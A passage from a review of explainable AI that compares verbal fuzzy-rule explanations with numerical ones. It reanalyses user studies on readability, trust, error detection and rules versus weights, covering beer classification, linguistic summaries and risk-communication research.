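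The classifier uses fuzzy rules learned with FURIA to sort beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength, and classifies 95.5% of 400 beers correctly. To explain why a beer isn't, say, a stout, both verbal methods look for the stout rule most similar to the beer. They describe the beer and each rule as a list of membership degrees, one for each term. One method rounds the degrees to 0 or 1 and counts the differences, while the other keeps the exact degrees and calculates the distance between the lists. In the surveys, the rounding method gave shorter explanations. The numerical method uses a genetic algorithm to search for the closest beer that the classifier would classify as a stout.

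One of the beers is a Belgian strong ale with a colour value of 28 and an alcohol content of 9.1%. The short verbal explanation is "Beer style would be Stout if color were black", and the numerical one is "if color were darker (30.501) and strength were smaller (0.078)". The long verbal explanation also includes the black colour, and adds low or low-medium bitterness and a strength that is "standard or high or very high". The numerical explanation also contains words such as "darker", so the study compares words alone with words plus numbers.

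### A score for complexity

Stepin and colleagues also propose a score that estimates how complex an explanation will seem to a reader:

complexity = λ · min(L, 150)/150 + (1 − λ) · (1/n) · Σ tᵢ/Tᵢ

Here L is the explanation's length in characters, n is the number of features in the dataset, tᵢ is the number of terms the explanation uses for feature i, and Tᵢ is the number of terms available for that feature. The weight λ is 0.5, and the first part reaches its maximum at 150 characters.

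The short explanation for the ale has 46 characters and uses one of five colour terms, so it scores 0.5 × 46/150 + 0.5 × (1/3) × (1/5) = 0.19. The numerical one has 90 characters and uses one of four phrases (such as "darker" and "slightly darker") for each of two features, so it scores 0.38. The long verbal one scores 0.68.

The six characters of "30.501" add only 0.02 to the score, but a reader who doesn't know the colour scale may find this value the hardest part of the sentence.

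Across the 15 explanations in the first survey, people found those with higher scores less readable (rank correlation −0.87) and less relevant (−0.69), but more informative (0.55). The score had no significant correlation with how trustworthy or accurate people found the explanations. Length makes up half of the score, which may account for most of the link with readability. Comparing the score with length alone would show whether counting the terms adds anything.

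### Ratings of the three versions

In the first survey, 18 people rated all three versions for five beers on 7-point scales. In the second, 60 people rated the same explanations on 5-point scales, but each person saw only one version. The table shows the average ratings.

| Survey | Aspect | Short verbal | Long verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1–7) | Informativeness | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
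| First (1–7) | Trustworthiness | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| First (1–7) | Accuracy | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| First (1–7) | Relevance | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 |
| First (1–7) | Readability | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 |
| Second (1–5) | Trustworthiness | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| Second (1–5) | Satisfaction | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.22 |

Stepin and colleagues tested the correlations with the complexity score, but not the differences between versions, most of which are small. The numerical version scored 0.12 points higher than the short verbal one on satisfaction. This difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.19 even if every rating counts as independent. The long version scored 1.5 points lower on readability, which is much harder to attribute to chance, so length seems to matter more to readability than the choice between words and numbers.

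The numerical version's lead on accuracy comes from only two of the five beers. For the other three, the short verbal version scored slightly higher. The numerical version's largest lead, 5.83 to 3.89, was for the Belgian strong ale, where it suggests changing both colour and strength and the short verbal version suggests changing only colour. People may have been judging the suggested change more than its wording.

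For two beers, the short verbal and numerical versions change the same single feature, so comparing them is fairer. One is a barleywine with 9.6% alcohol. In the verbal version, it would be an IPA "if strength were high", and in the numerical version, "if strength were smaller (0.085)". Brewers defined "high" as 6.7% to 9.0%, so "high" here means a weaker beer, although many readers would take it to mean a stronger one. The verbal version was rated 4.67 for accuracy, and the numerical version 5.50.

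The other beer is an IPA with 8.3% alcohol, which would be a barleywine if its strength were "very high" in one version of the explanation, or "bigger (0.096)" in the other. Here both versions make it clear that the beer has to be stronger, and their accuracy ratings were almost the same (4.78 and 4.67). The word "smaller" may therefore have helped more than the number 0.085, but two beers are too few to tell.

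Most participants were also unlike typical users. In the first survey, 12 of the 18 listed explainable AI as an area of expertise and nine listed fuzzy logic. In the second, 29 of the 53 who gave their expertise listed explainable AI. Stepin and colleagues limit their conclusions to people like these and plan to test non-experts.

The surveys also measured people's opinions of the explanations rather than how well they understood them. "Accuracy" was the participants' impression of how precisely an explanation described the other style, and nobody had to predict the classifier's decisions. A better test would show people the same condition written as "debt is high", "debt is above 42%" or "debt is high (above 42%)", then ask them to predict the model's decisions for new applicants.

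Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured how accurately 127 people predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Participants understood explanations that referred to categories more readily than those that referred to continuous features. This gives some support to linguistic terms, because they turn a continuous feature into something like a set of categories. But these terms are less clear-cut than a category such as "has a job", because a reader still has to guess whether a debt of 40% is "high".

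### Can people spot the classifier's errors?

The beer study by Fernández and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding, because its 26 fuzzy systems specialists had to judge whether a fuzzy tree was right. Half of them read a longer verbal explanation that also covered which terms were usual for the style and which weren't. For example, the regular explanation might be that a beer is a stout because it has a brown or black colour and a "session" (the weakest category) or "standard" strength. The longer version adds that session strength is unusual for a stout.

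Each participant saw four classifications, two right and two wrong, and judged each one correct, incorrect or doubtful. The table shows numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tree's classification | Right answers with context (of 13) | Right answers without context (of 13) | Time with context | Time without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | 12 | 13 | 1:24 | 0:59 |
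| Correct, low confidence | 8 | 7 | 1:06 | 0:50 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 1 | 1:11 | 1:06 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 3 | 1 | 1:22 | 0:29 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that context makes people better at detecting errors, but slower. They don't report a significance test, and the groups' totals differ by only three right answers out of 52. Even the largest gap, three people against one, would often arise by chance.

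The numbers in the last two rows are low because eight of the 13 people in each group accepted each wrong classification as correct, and most of the others were doubtful. Yet 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the explanations and context were useful. People can evidently find an explanation helpful and still miss an error, so the favourable ratings in other studies are weak evidence of understanding.

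The study can't show whether numbers would have worked better than words, because both groups read explanations in words and saw a diagram of the tree with the beer's measurements and membership degrees.

### Ratings of texts and linguistic summaries

Other evaluations test whether people like verbal explanations but don't compare them with numerical ones. *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language* (2017) reports encouraging results for explaining fuzzy systems in text, based on a web survey about classifying leaves. However, an expert wrote the text by hand, and software might not write it as well.

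Baaj and Poli (2019) automated the writing of explanations in *Natural Language Generation of Explanations of Fuzzy Inference Decisions*. Their algorithm identifies the conditions that determined how strongly each rule fired, then turns the result into text. They tested it on a system that classifies pasta and reported good transparency, consistency and overall effectiveness. According to Stepin and colleagues, the explanations were satisfactory and convincing, but too repetitive for a general audience.

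Wrede, Winands and Wilbik (2022), in *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems*, evaluated sentences such as "Almost all flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica". "Almost all" also represents a fuzzy set, defined over the share of such flowers that belong to the class. Membership rises from 0 at a share of 90% to 1 at 95%. The sentence's validity is the membership degree of the actual share. Here it is 0.73, so the share must be about 94%. Replacing "almost all" with "most" raises the validity to 1, because "most" has full membership from 85% upwards.

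Wrede and colleagues interviewed nine AI experts aged 22 to 31 about five such explanations, three for iris flowers and two for types of glass. Average understandability ranged from 3.77 to 4.55 on a 5-point scale. The participants knew how the quantifiers ranked, from "quite some" up to "almost all", but not which percentages they stood for. They struggled most with vague ones such as "many", and two proposed writing "about 60%" instead.

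In one example from the interviews, the wording hid how small a difference was. The nine participants compared two sentences stating that "many" glass particles of a certain kind came from one type of window. The first had two conditions and a validity of 0.27, and the second had four conditions and a validity of 0.79. All of them preferred the second, mainly for its higher validity. But the validity of "many" rises from 0 at a share of 60% to 1 at 65%, so the two sentences correspond to shares of about 61% and 64%. The two extra conditions raised the share by less than three percentage points, which would have been obvious if the sentences had given percentages.

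*How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression. The system uses fuzzy rules and summaries to describe how acoustic features of patients' speech relate to their mental state. Of the respondents, 75% agreed that the descriptions addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7% agreed that they would help psychiatrists in daily care. These percentages would fit a group of only 12 people, with nine and eleven agreeing. The respondents were more critical of the clarity of the descriptions and the evidence for them. Although the overall response was positive, the criticism of clarity is disappointing because linguistic terms are supposed to make explanations clear.

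### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now put the reasoning of fuzzy rules into natural prose. In *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems*, Perez-Ferreiro, Catala and colleagues (2025) do this with rules about heart disease. They found significant differences in hallucinations (made-up content) between the set-ups they tested, which they take as a sign of good faithfulness. The texts were also significantly shorter, with no loss of accuracy. These findings are about the texts themselves, and a patient could read a faithful, concise text and still misunderstand what "high" cholesterol means.

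*Générer une explication textuelle à l'ère des LLMs* compares a language model with a traditional text generator for explaining fuzzy systems. Part of its motivation is research showing that textual explanations increase users' confidence in a decision. More confidence isn't always desirable, however, and the fuzzy specialists who accepted the tree's mistakes, for example, should have been less confident.

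Two studies without fuzzy rules tested how people rate explanations written by language models. In *Rule2Text* (2025), three language models explained logical rules extracted from large collections of facts. People's ratings of the explanations' accuracy and clarity were encouraging, but complex rules remained a challenge. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared explanations written by language models with highlighted words for identifying fake reviews. Participants rated the written explanations higher on all six dimensions, including understandability, and most of the effects were large. However, a preference for prose over highlighting is little evidence of whether prose should express quantities in words or numbers.

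### How differently people read the same word

Many studies on risk have tested how people translate words into numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies that together asked people for numerical estimates of 145 expressions. On average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk and "very likely" to mean 84%, but the estimates varied widely within and between studies.

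Experts don't agree on a standard either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares official scales on which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. A 95% probability is therefore "likely" only on the IPCC scale.

The frequency labels for side effects in medicine leaflets are closer to linguistic terms, because regulators define each one as a range of numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

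These misreadings can affect what people do. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis, found that verbal descriptions of side effects influenced hypothetical decisions about taking a drug more than numerical ones did. An applicant who reads that people with their debts are "rarely" approved might similarly give up on an application that had a reasonable chance.

How people match words to numbers also depends on which they start from. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, people saw a frequency and chose one of the official labels for it. For a risk of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official label for that risk. Those who chose "common" applied it to a risk of 0.5%, far below the statin patients' average of 34.2%. The two studies tested different people, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a designer who asks users to label numbers may get quite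 different fuzzy sets from one who asks what numbers a label brings to mind.

People might not misread "high debt" as badly. Small probabilities are hard to judge, and a side effect may seem more likely because it is unpleasant. People have more experience with debts and ages, although a loan officer's experience differs from an applicant's.

### Does printing the number help?

Printing the number next to the word seems to help, but readers have to see the number when they read the word. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that people's interpretations of the IPCC's terms were largely inconsistent with the official ranges, and that giving them the conversion table helped only slightly.

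In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested where to put the numbers with 924 people, using US intelligence agencies' terms for probabilities. Some participants saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open a table or hover over the term to see it, and a control group saw no numbers. Only the brackets substantially improved understanding. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time with brackets and 32% without numbers. This is an argument for writing "debt is high (above 42%)" in a fuzzy explanation rather than linking to the membership functions.

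Adding a number to the word doesn't remove all the variation in how people interpret it. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* surveyed 1,003 adults in England using the European Commission's recommended descriptors, which combine a label with a frequency. For "common" side effects, which affect at most about 1 in 10 patients, 45% of participants thought they would be likely or very likely to experience them. Some of these people may have understood the frequency correctly but consider 1 in 10 "likely". The answer scale was also verbal, so the responses depend on how each person interprets its words.

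Adding a verbal label to a number may even weaken the number's effect on decisions. One subgroup analysis in *Words or numbers?* found that a label changed this effect, but the analysis relied on a single study and was not planned in advance. The evidence is weak, but it is a reason to test "above 42%" alone as well as "high (above 42%)".

Numbers can also be hard to understand, depending on how they are written. Some readers in the side-effect experiments understood frequencies such as "1 in 20" better than percentages, according to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*. The beer explanations gave alcohol content as 0.085 instead of "8.5% alcohol", as it would appear on the bottle.

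### Type-2 fuzzy sets

Fuzzy researchers account for differences in how readers understand a word by including them in the model. An ordinary fuzzy set, or type-1 set, gives each value a single membership degree. In a type-2 fuzzy set, the degree is itself uncertain. The most common kind, the interval type-2 set, gives each value a lower and an upper degree, so the membership curve becomes a band. The band is wider at values where people disagree more about how well the word applies.

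Suppose a bank asks its staff what "high" debt means. They all agree that repayments of 10% of income aren't high at all, but some consider repayments fully high from 50%, and others only from 80%. Repayments of 40% are then high to degree (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75 for the first group and (40 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.43 for the second. The interval type-2 set gives repayments of 40% the degree [0.43, 0.75]. If "low" is the complement of "high", its degree is [0.25, 0.57].

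The 30-year-old applicant from the earlier examples is "young" to degree 0.75. With the minimum, the applicant satisfies the two rules about young people to these degrees:

- IF age is young AND debt is high THEN refuse: 0.43 to 0.75
- IF age is young AND debt is low THEN approve: 0.25 to 0.57

If the surrogate follows its strongest rule, it predicts refusal under the first group's meaning of "high" and approval under the second group's. A type-1 set would not show this disagreement, because it assigns each value a single degree of membership. Most type-2 systems also lose it in their final result, because they have to reduce the intervals to one output. Taking the midpoints, for instance, gives 0.59 for refusal and 0.41 for approval.

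The applicant still reads the same sentence, "age is young AND debt is high", and doesn't know which meaning of "high" the surrogate used. Modelling the disagreement therefore doesn't resolve it for any individual reader, and it doesn't necessarily make the surrogate more faithful, because the black box's decision doesn't depend on how the staff use the word.

The width of the band could be more useful for choosing the wording. If the lower and upper degrees of "high" are close together at the applicant's debt, most readers will probably agree that the word fits. If they are as far apart as 0.43 and 0.75, the software could print the number instead of the word. This would require surveying the people who will read the explanations, because a band based on loan officers' answers might not suit applicants.

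The terms could also be adapted to each reader. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews that found that each person interprets a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ substantially between people. Other studies it discusses found that context can change a person's interpretation. If people are as consistent about "high debt", software could ask each reader where high debt begins and build an ordinary fuzzy set from the answer. The applicant and the loan officer might then read different words about the same decision, and they would need the numbers to discuss it.

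## Do if-then rules help people more than other explanations?

Most experiments on rule explanations use crisp rules, whose conditions, such as "debt > 35%", either hold or don't. Some of their results should carry over to fuzzy rules, because readers of both kinds have to combine conditions with AND, and long rules take more effort than short ones. The main difference is that readers of a crisp decision tree follow only one branch, whereas readers of fuzzy rules have to judge how well each word fits and, if the prediction combines several rules by voting, weigh those rules against each other. Weighing rules is similar to adding up the weights in a LIME explanation, so experiments on weights may be as relevant to fuzzy rules combined by voting as experiments on crisp rules.

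The experiments also measure different things: whether people like an explanation, and whether it helps them predict the model's output, notice its errors, or make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the beer study, most of the specialists found the explanations useful but accepted the tree's mistakes.

### Tables, trees and lists of rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions apply to weighted combinations of features. In problem-solving tasks, people were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which they also voted the easiest to use.

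A table can contain the same rules as a list, so this result is mainly about layout. Layout probably matters for fuzzy rules too. Hüllermeier's eight rules for dyeing polyester contain a conflict and several gaps that are much easier to see in a table than in a list.

Later papers cite Huysmans and colleagues' experiment for different conclusions. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* cites it for the advantage of tables, but mentions only three of the four formats, omitting oblique rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, cite it as evidence that larger models are harder to understand. By their account, people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as the models grew, though the link was weaker in parts of the experiment. They report that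 a later experiment, *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, found a clear relationship of the same kind for decision trees. Neither conclusion supports the claim that rules are easier to understand than other explanations, because the experiment compared four ways of writing rules.

Tables are not always the best format. *Visual Exploration* also cites an experiment in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with tables. In another, people did better with structured if-then-else text than with either when they had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. The results may differ because the best format depends on the task. For example, a loan applicant starts with known values and looks for the outcome, while a regulator may start with refusals and look for the conditions that cause them.

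### Rules against weights

A more direct test is whether rules help people predict a model better than weights do. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, tests anchors, which are rules that nearly guarantee the model's prediction wherever they apply. It reports that people predicted the model's behaviour on new cases with less effort and higher precision using anchors than using linear explanations or no explanation.

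Hase and Bansal (2020, *Evaluating Explainable AI*) didn't find that if-then rules helped people more than other explanations. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. All the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used the Adult dataset to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

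In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the network's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the network's output for the altered version. In a second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by answering the underlying question correctly.

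The table shows the results for LIME and Anchors, two of the five methods they tested. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Measure | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, income data | +11.3 | +5.0 |
| Change in accuracy, film reviews | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Change in accuracy, forward test | +5.7 | +0.9 |
| Change in accuracy, counterfactual test | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Average rating, income data (1–7) | 5.36 | 4.99 |
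| Average rating, film reviews (1–7) | 4.78 | 3.86 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data is statistically significant (p = 0.014), and it wouldn't remain so after a standard correction for testing ten combinations of method and data. The results also don't show that LIME is better than Anchors, because the 6.2-point gap between them on the income data has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The two studies may disagree because they measured success differently. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every case, and they point out that the test in *Anchors* did not. Suppose an anchor applies to 20% of new cases, and people are right about 95% of those and 60% of the rest. If they answer only when the anchor applies, their precision is 95%, but if they have to answer every time, their accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. A linear explanation that led to 75% accuracy on all cases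 would score below the anchor's 95% precision but above its 67% accuracy.

An anchor gives no information about predictions outside its coverage, as one of Hase and Bansal's examples shows. The network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied. A fuzzy rule base usually has rules for neighbouring terms as well, so it could cover an altered case, but this can help only readers who see those rules.

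People's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the network's output better when they rated an explanation highly. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in their accuracy of somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

### When rules win and when weights win

The best recent evidence suggests that neither rules nor weights are better in general. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recruited 340 people online and showed them either a small decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a random mixture of the two. Both were global surrogates for a neural network that classified either wines by quality or mushrooms as poisonous or edible. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms didn't help. Each person made 40 predictions,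 some with the explanation on screen and others from memory, and then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one feature.

With the explanation on screen, people predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time using rules and 65.6% using weights. For wine, people working from memory were correct 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with rules. When the explanation was removed, accuracy fell by about 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine for people with rules, but did not change significantly for people with weights.

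Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules did well on the mushroom dataset because it has more non-linear relationships and its tree was slightly smaller. Greater fidelity can't be the reason, since they chose cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. Differences in mental work seem more likely. In a preliminary study with 24 students, those using rules followed a path through the tree. Those using weights either did rough multiplication or just noted which large values counted for or against each type. One student found the sum hard to judge when it was close to zero, a problem that doesn't arise when following a path.

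The difficulty with rules was remembering them. Another student recalled a threshold of 0.56 when the correct one was 0.72. Linguistic terms could help here, because "alcohol is high" is probably easier to remember than a number. But participants saw only numerical thresholds, and someone who remembers the word still has to know where "high" begins.

Changing the network's output was harder than predicting it. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms the formats didn't differ significantly. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered. That is risky with any surrogate, as LORE's counterfactuals showed. In Rawshan and colleagues' cognitive model, simulated users succeeded more often if they moved further past the boundary. Someone who reads "if debt were low" might aim for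 the middle of "low" and make a larger change, but the experiment didn't include such rules.

The results apply to people who had learned to read the explanations. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, nearly half of everyone who took it. A bank couldn't limit its explanations to applicants who passed such a test.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), more correct explanations didn't always help people predict a model better either. The study used explanations that resembled feature attributions and made some less correct by shifting the highlighted part of the data. At 70% and 55% correctness, people did little better than chance. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but still described the model's rule incorrectly. The explanations weren't rules, but the results suggest that readers would hardly notice a difference in fidelity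 as small as the one between Tekin's fuzzy rules and decision trees.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in their place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. For example, a language model that has learned which applicants banks usually refuse might predict a refusal without using the rule, and so score well even if the explanation is useless. Comparing the language model's predictions with and without the explanation, as Hase and Bansal did with people, would help reveal this.

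### What makes rules slow to read

Other things besides the number of conditions make rules difficult. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) varied the size of a rule set, the number of repeated terms, and the number of "cognitive chunks". Miller's chunks were familiar units, but here the term also covers new concepts that the explanation defines. In one example, the situation counts as "windy" if an alien is "checking the news" or "coughing", and later rules can then use "windy" as a condition.

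Defining a new concept shortens the later rules but gives the reader something extra to learn. Narayanan and colleagues (2018) expected new concepts to slow people down. In a later version of the study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster when a concept was named than when its long definition was repeated throughout the rules. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the 2018 study had 100 participants, who were slower and less satisfied when explanations were larger, repeated variables or introduced more concepts.

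Linguistic terms are chunks of this kind, because "high debt" names a set defined elsewhere. A loan officer whose idea of high debt matches the surrogate's definition can use the term without extra effort. An applicant who has to look up the membership function must learn a new definition, which is harder than the one for "windy" because it involves degrees. So counting "debt is high" as simpler than "debt > 35%", as Tekin does when comparing fuzzy rules with trees, is justified only for readers who already know the term.

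### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

People may find a long rule more convincing than a short one, even if it takes them longer to read. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by how accurately people apply a model, from plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. By these definitions, a rule can be very easy to apply but not at all plausible.

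To see how length affects plausibility, they showed people on a crowdsourcing platform pairs of rules and asked which seemed more plausible. The rules in each pair were generally about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases, but usually differed in length. For example, these two rules from their mushroom data cover 2,160 and 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones:

- IF odour is foul THEN poisonous
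- IF veil is white AND gills are close together AND there are no bruises AND there is one ring AND stalk above the ring is silky THEN poisonous

The data are 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules from four datasets. A positive correlation in the table means that people preferred longer rules. The last column gives the results for a separate group, who first had to pass a test on the meaning of "and".

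| Dataset | Pairs | Correlation with length | Correlation after the test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People never showed a significant preference for shorter rules, and they preferred longer ones when the rules were about cities or mushrooms. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. The analysis also treats each judgment as independent, although many came from the same people or concerned the same pair, so the reported p-values are probably too low.

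One proposed explanation for the preference for longer rules is the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, people read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The parallel with rules is inexact because adding a condition can make a rule's conclusion more reliable for the cases that fit the whole IF part, even though it can't make a case more likely to fit. Preferring a longer rule is therefore not a logical error in itself, and it was unjustified in the rule experiment only to the extent that the longer rules were no more accurate.

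People may also have misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just people who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule this way would think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases. The test on "and" was meant to rule this out, and the preference for longer rules did disappear for cities, though not for mushrooms. But with the test, the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. This made the groups less comparable, so the change in preference may partly reflect who remained.

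Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested whether people consider how much evidence supports a rule. In one pair, a rule that films in English have bad ratings was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). Another, restricted to films released in 2010, was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first figure and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference between them is not meaningful. When people saw both the percentage and the number of cases, their preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not with the number of cases (−0.08). Fuzzy methods that attach a confidence or degree of support to each rule could mislead readers in the same way, even if they also print the number of cases.

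The audience also matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the data concerned labour, which they were expected to know about. The students preferred smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they probably knew less about. In an older study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a list of weights for every feature, sorted into evidence for and against. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Huysmans and colleagues, who measured how well people used the models, because a doctor might trust a longer explanation but make more mistakes with it.

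The preference for longer rules could tempt designers of surrogates to add conditions that a doctor expects to see, even if the black box ignores those features. This could make a rule more plausible but less faithful to the black box.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) lists twenty biases, heuristics and related effects that could distort how people read rules, along with ways to counteract many of them. It found no earlier study of these effects that focused on machine learning, so most of the items are still hypotheses from general psychology.

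### Do rules help people notice wrong advice?

The most serious risk is that a rule persuades people to accept a wrong decision. van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested this with a fictitious system that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The participants didn't have diabetes but imagined that they did. One group saw rules, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice was right and one where different advice was right. A third group saw no explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so errors in a surrogate could not have affected the results.

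The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, 45 people predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and chose the factor that decided it. Rules made people significantly better at choosing the factor, although people without explanations still got nearly 70% right, when guessing would get 33%. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice (p = 0.264). The test statistic printed with this p-value must be a misprint, because it is the same as the one for choosing the factor and would imply a highly significant result.

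People who saw rules also rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations did. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well people predicted the advice (−0.01) and had only a weak, non-significant correlation with how well they identified the factor (0.19). The rules seem to have increased people's confidence more than their ability to predict the system.

In the second experiment, another 45 people learned from feedback that the system was right only two-thirds of the time. They then made 30 decisions while seeing its advice. People followed the advice significantly more often with rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001) than without explanations, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions (p = 0.192).

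People chose between two options each time, so following correct advice adds a correct decision and following wrong advice removes one. If people follow advice more often but make no more correct decisions, about half of the additional advice they follow must be wrong. Explanations that helped people tell good advice from bad would have led them to follow more correct advice and less wrong advice.

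The evidence that rules in particular are persuasive is weak. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rule group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and they note that this affected the results. The effect of rules was barely significant even after the exclusion (p = 0.049) and could easily be due to chance. The effect of examples is much clearer, but the difference between rules and examples wasn't significant (p = 0.068). *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* states more broadly that both kinds of explanation often increase people's reliance on predictions, including incorrect ones.

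A faithful rule may not be enough to reveal a mistake. In this experiment, the system followed its own rules consistently, but some of the thresholds were wrong. For example, it recommended a higher dose only above 31 °C, when the correct limit was 26 °C. At 28 °C, the explanation would accurately describe how the system reached its wrong advice, so someone who checked only whether the advice followed from the rule would miss the error.

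A patient who knew the correct limit could still notice the error, because the explanation included the number. A fuzzy explanation might hide the error, because "IF temperature is high THEN take a higher dose" could describe both the correct rule and the faulty one.
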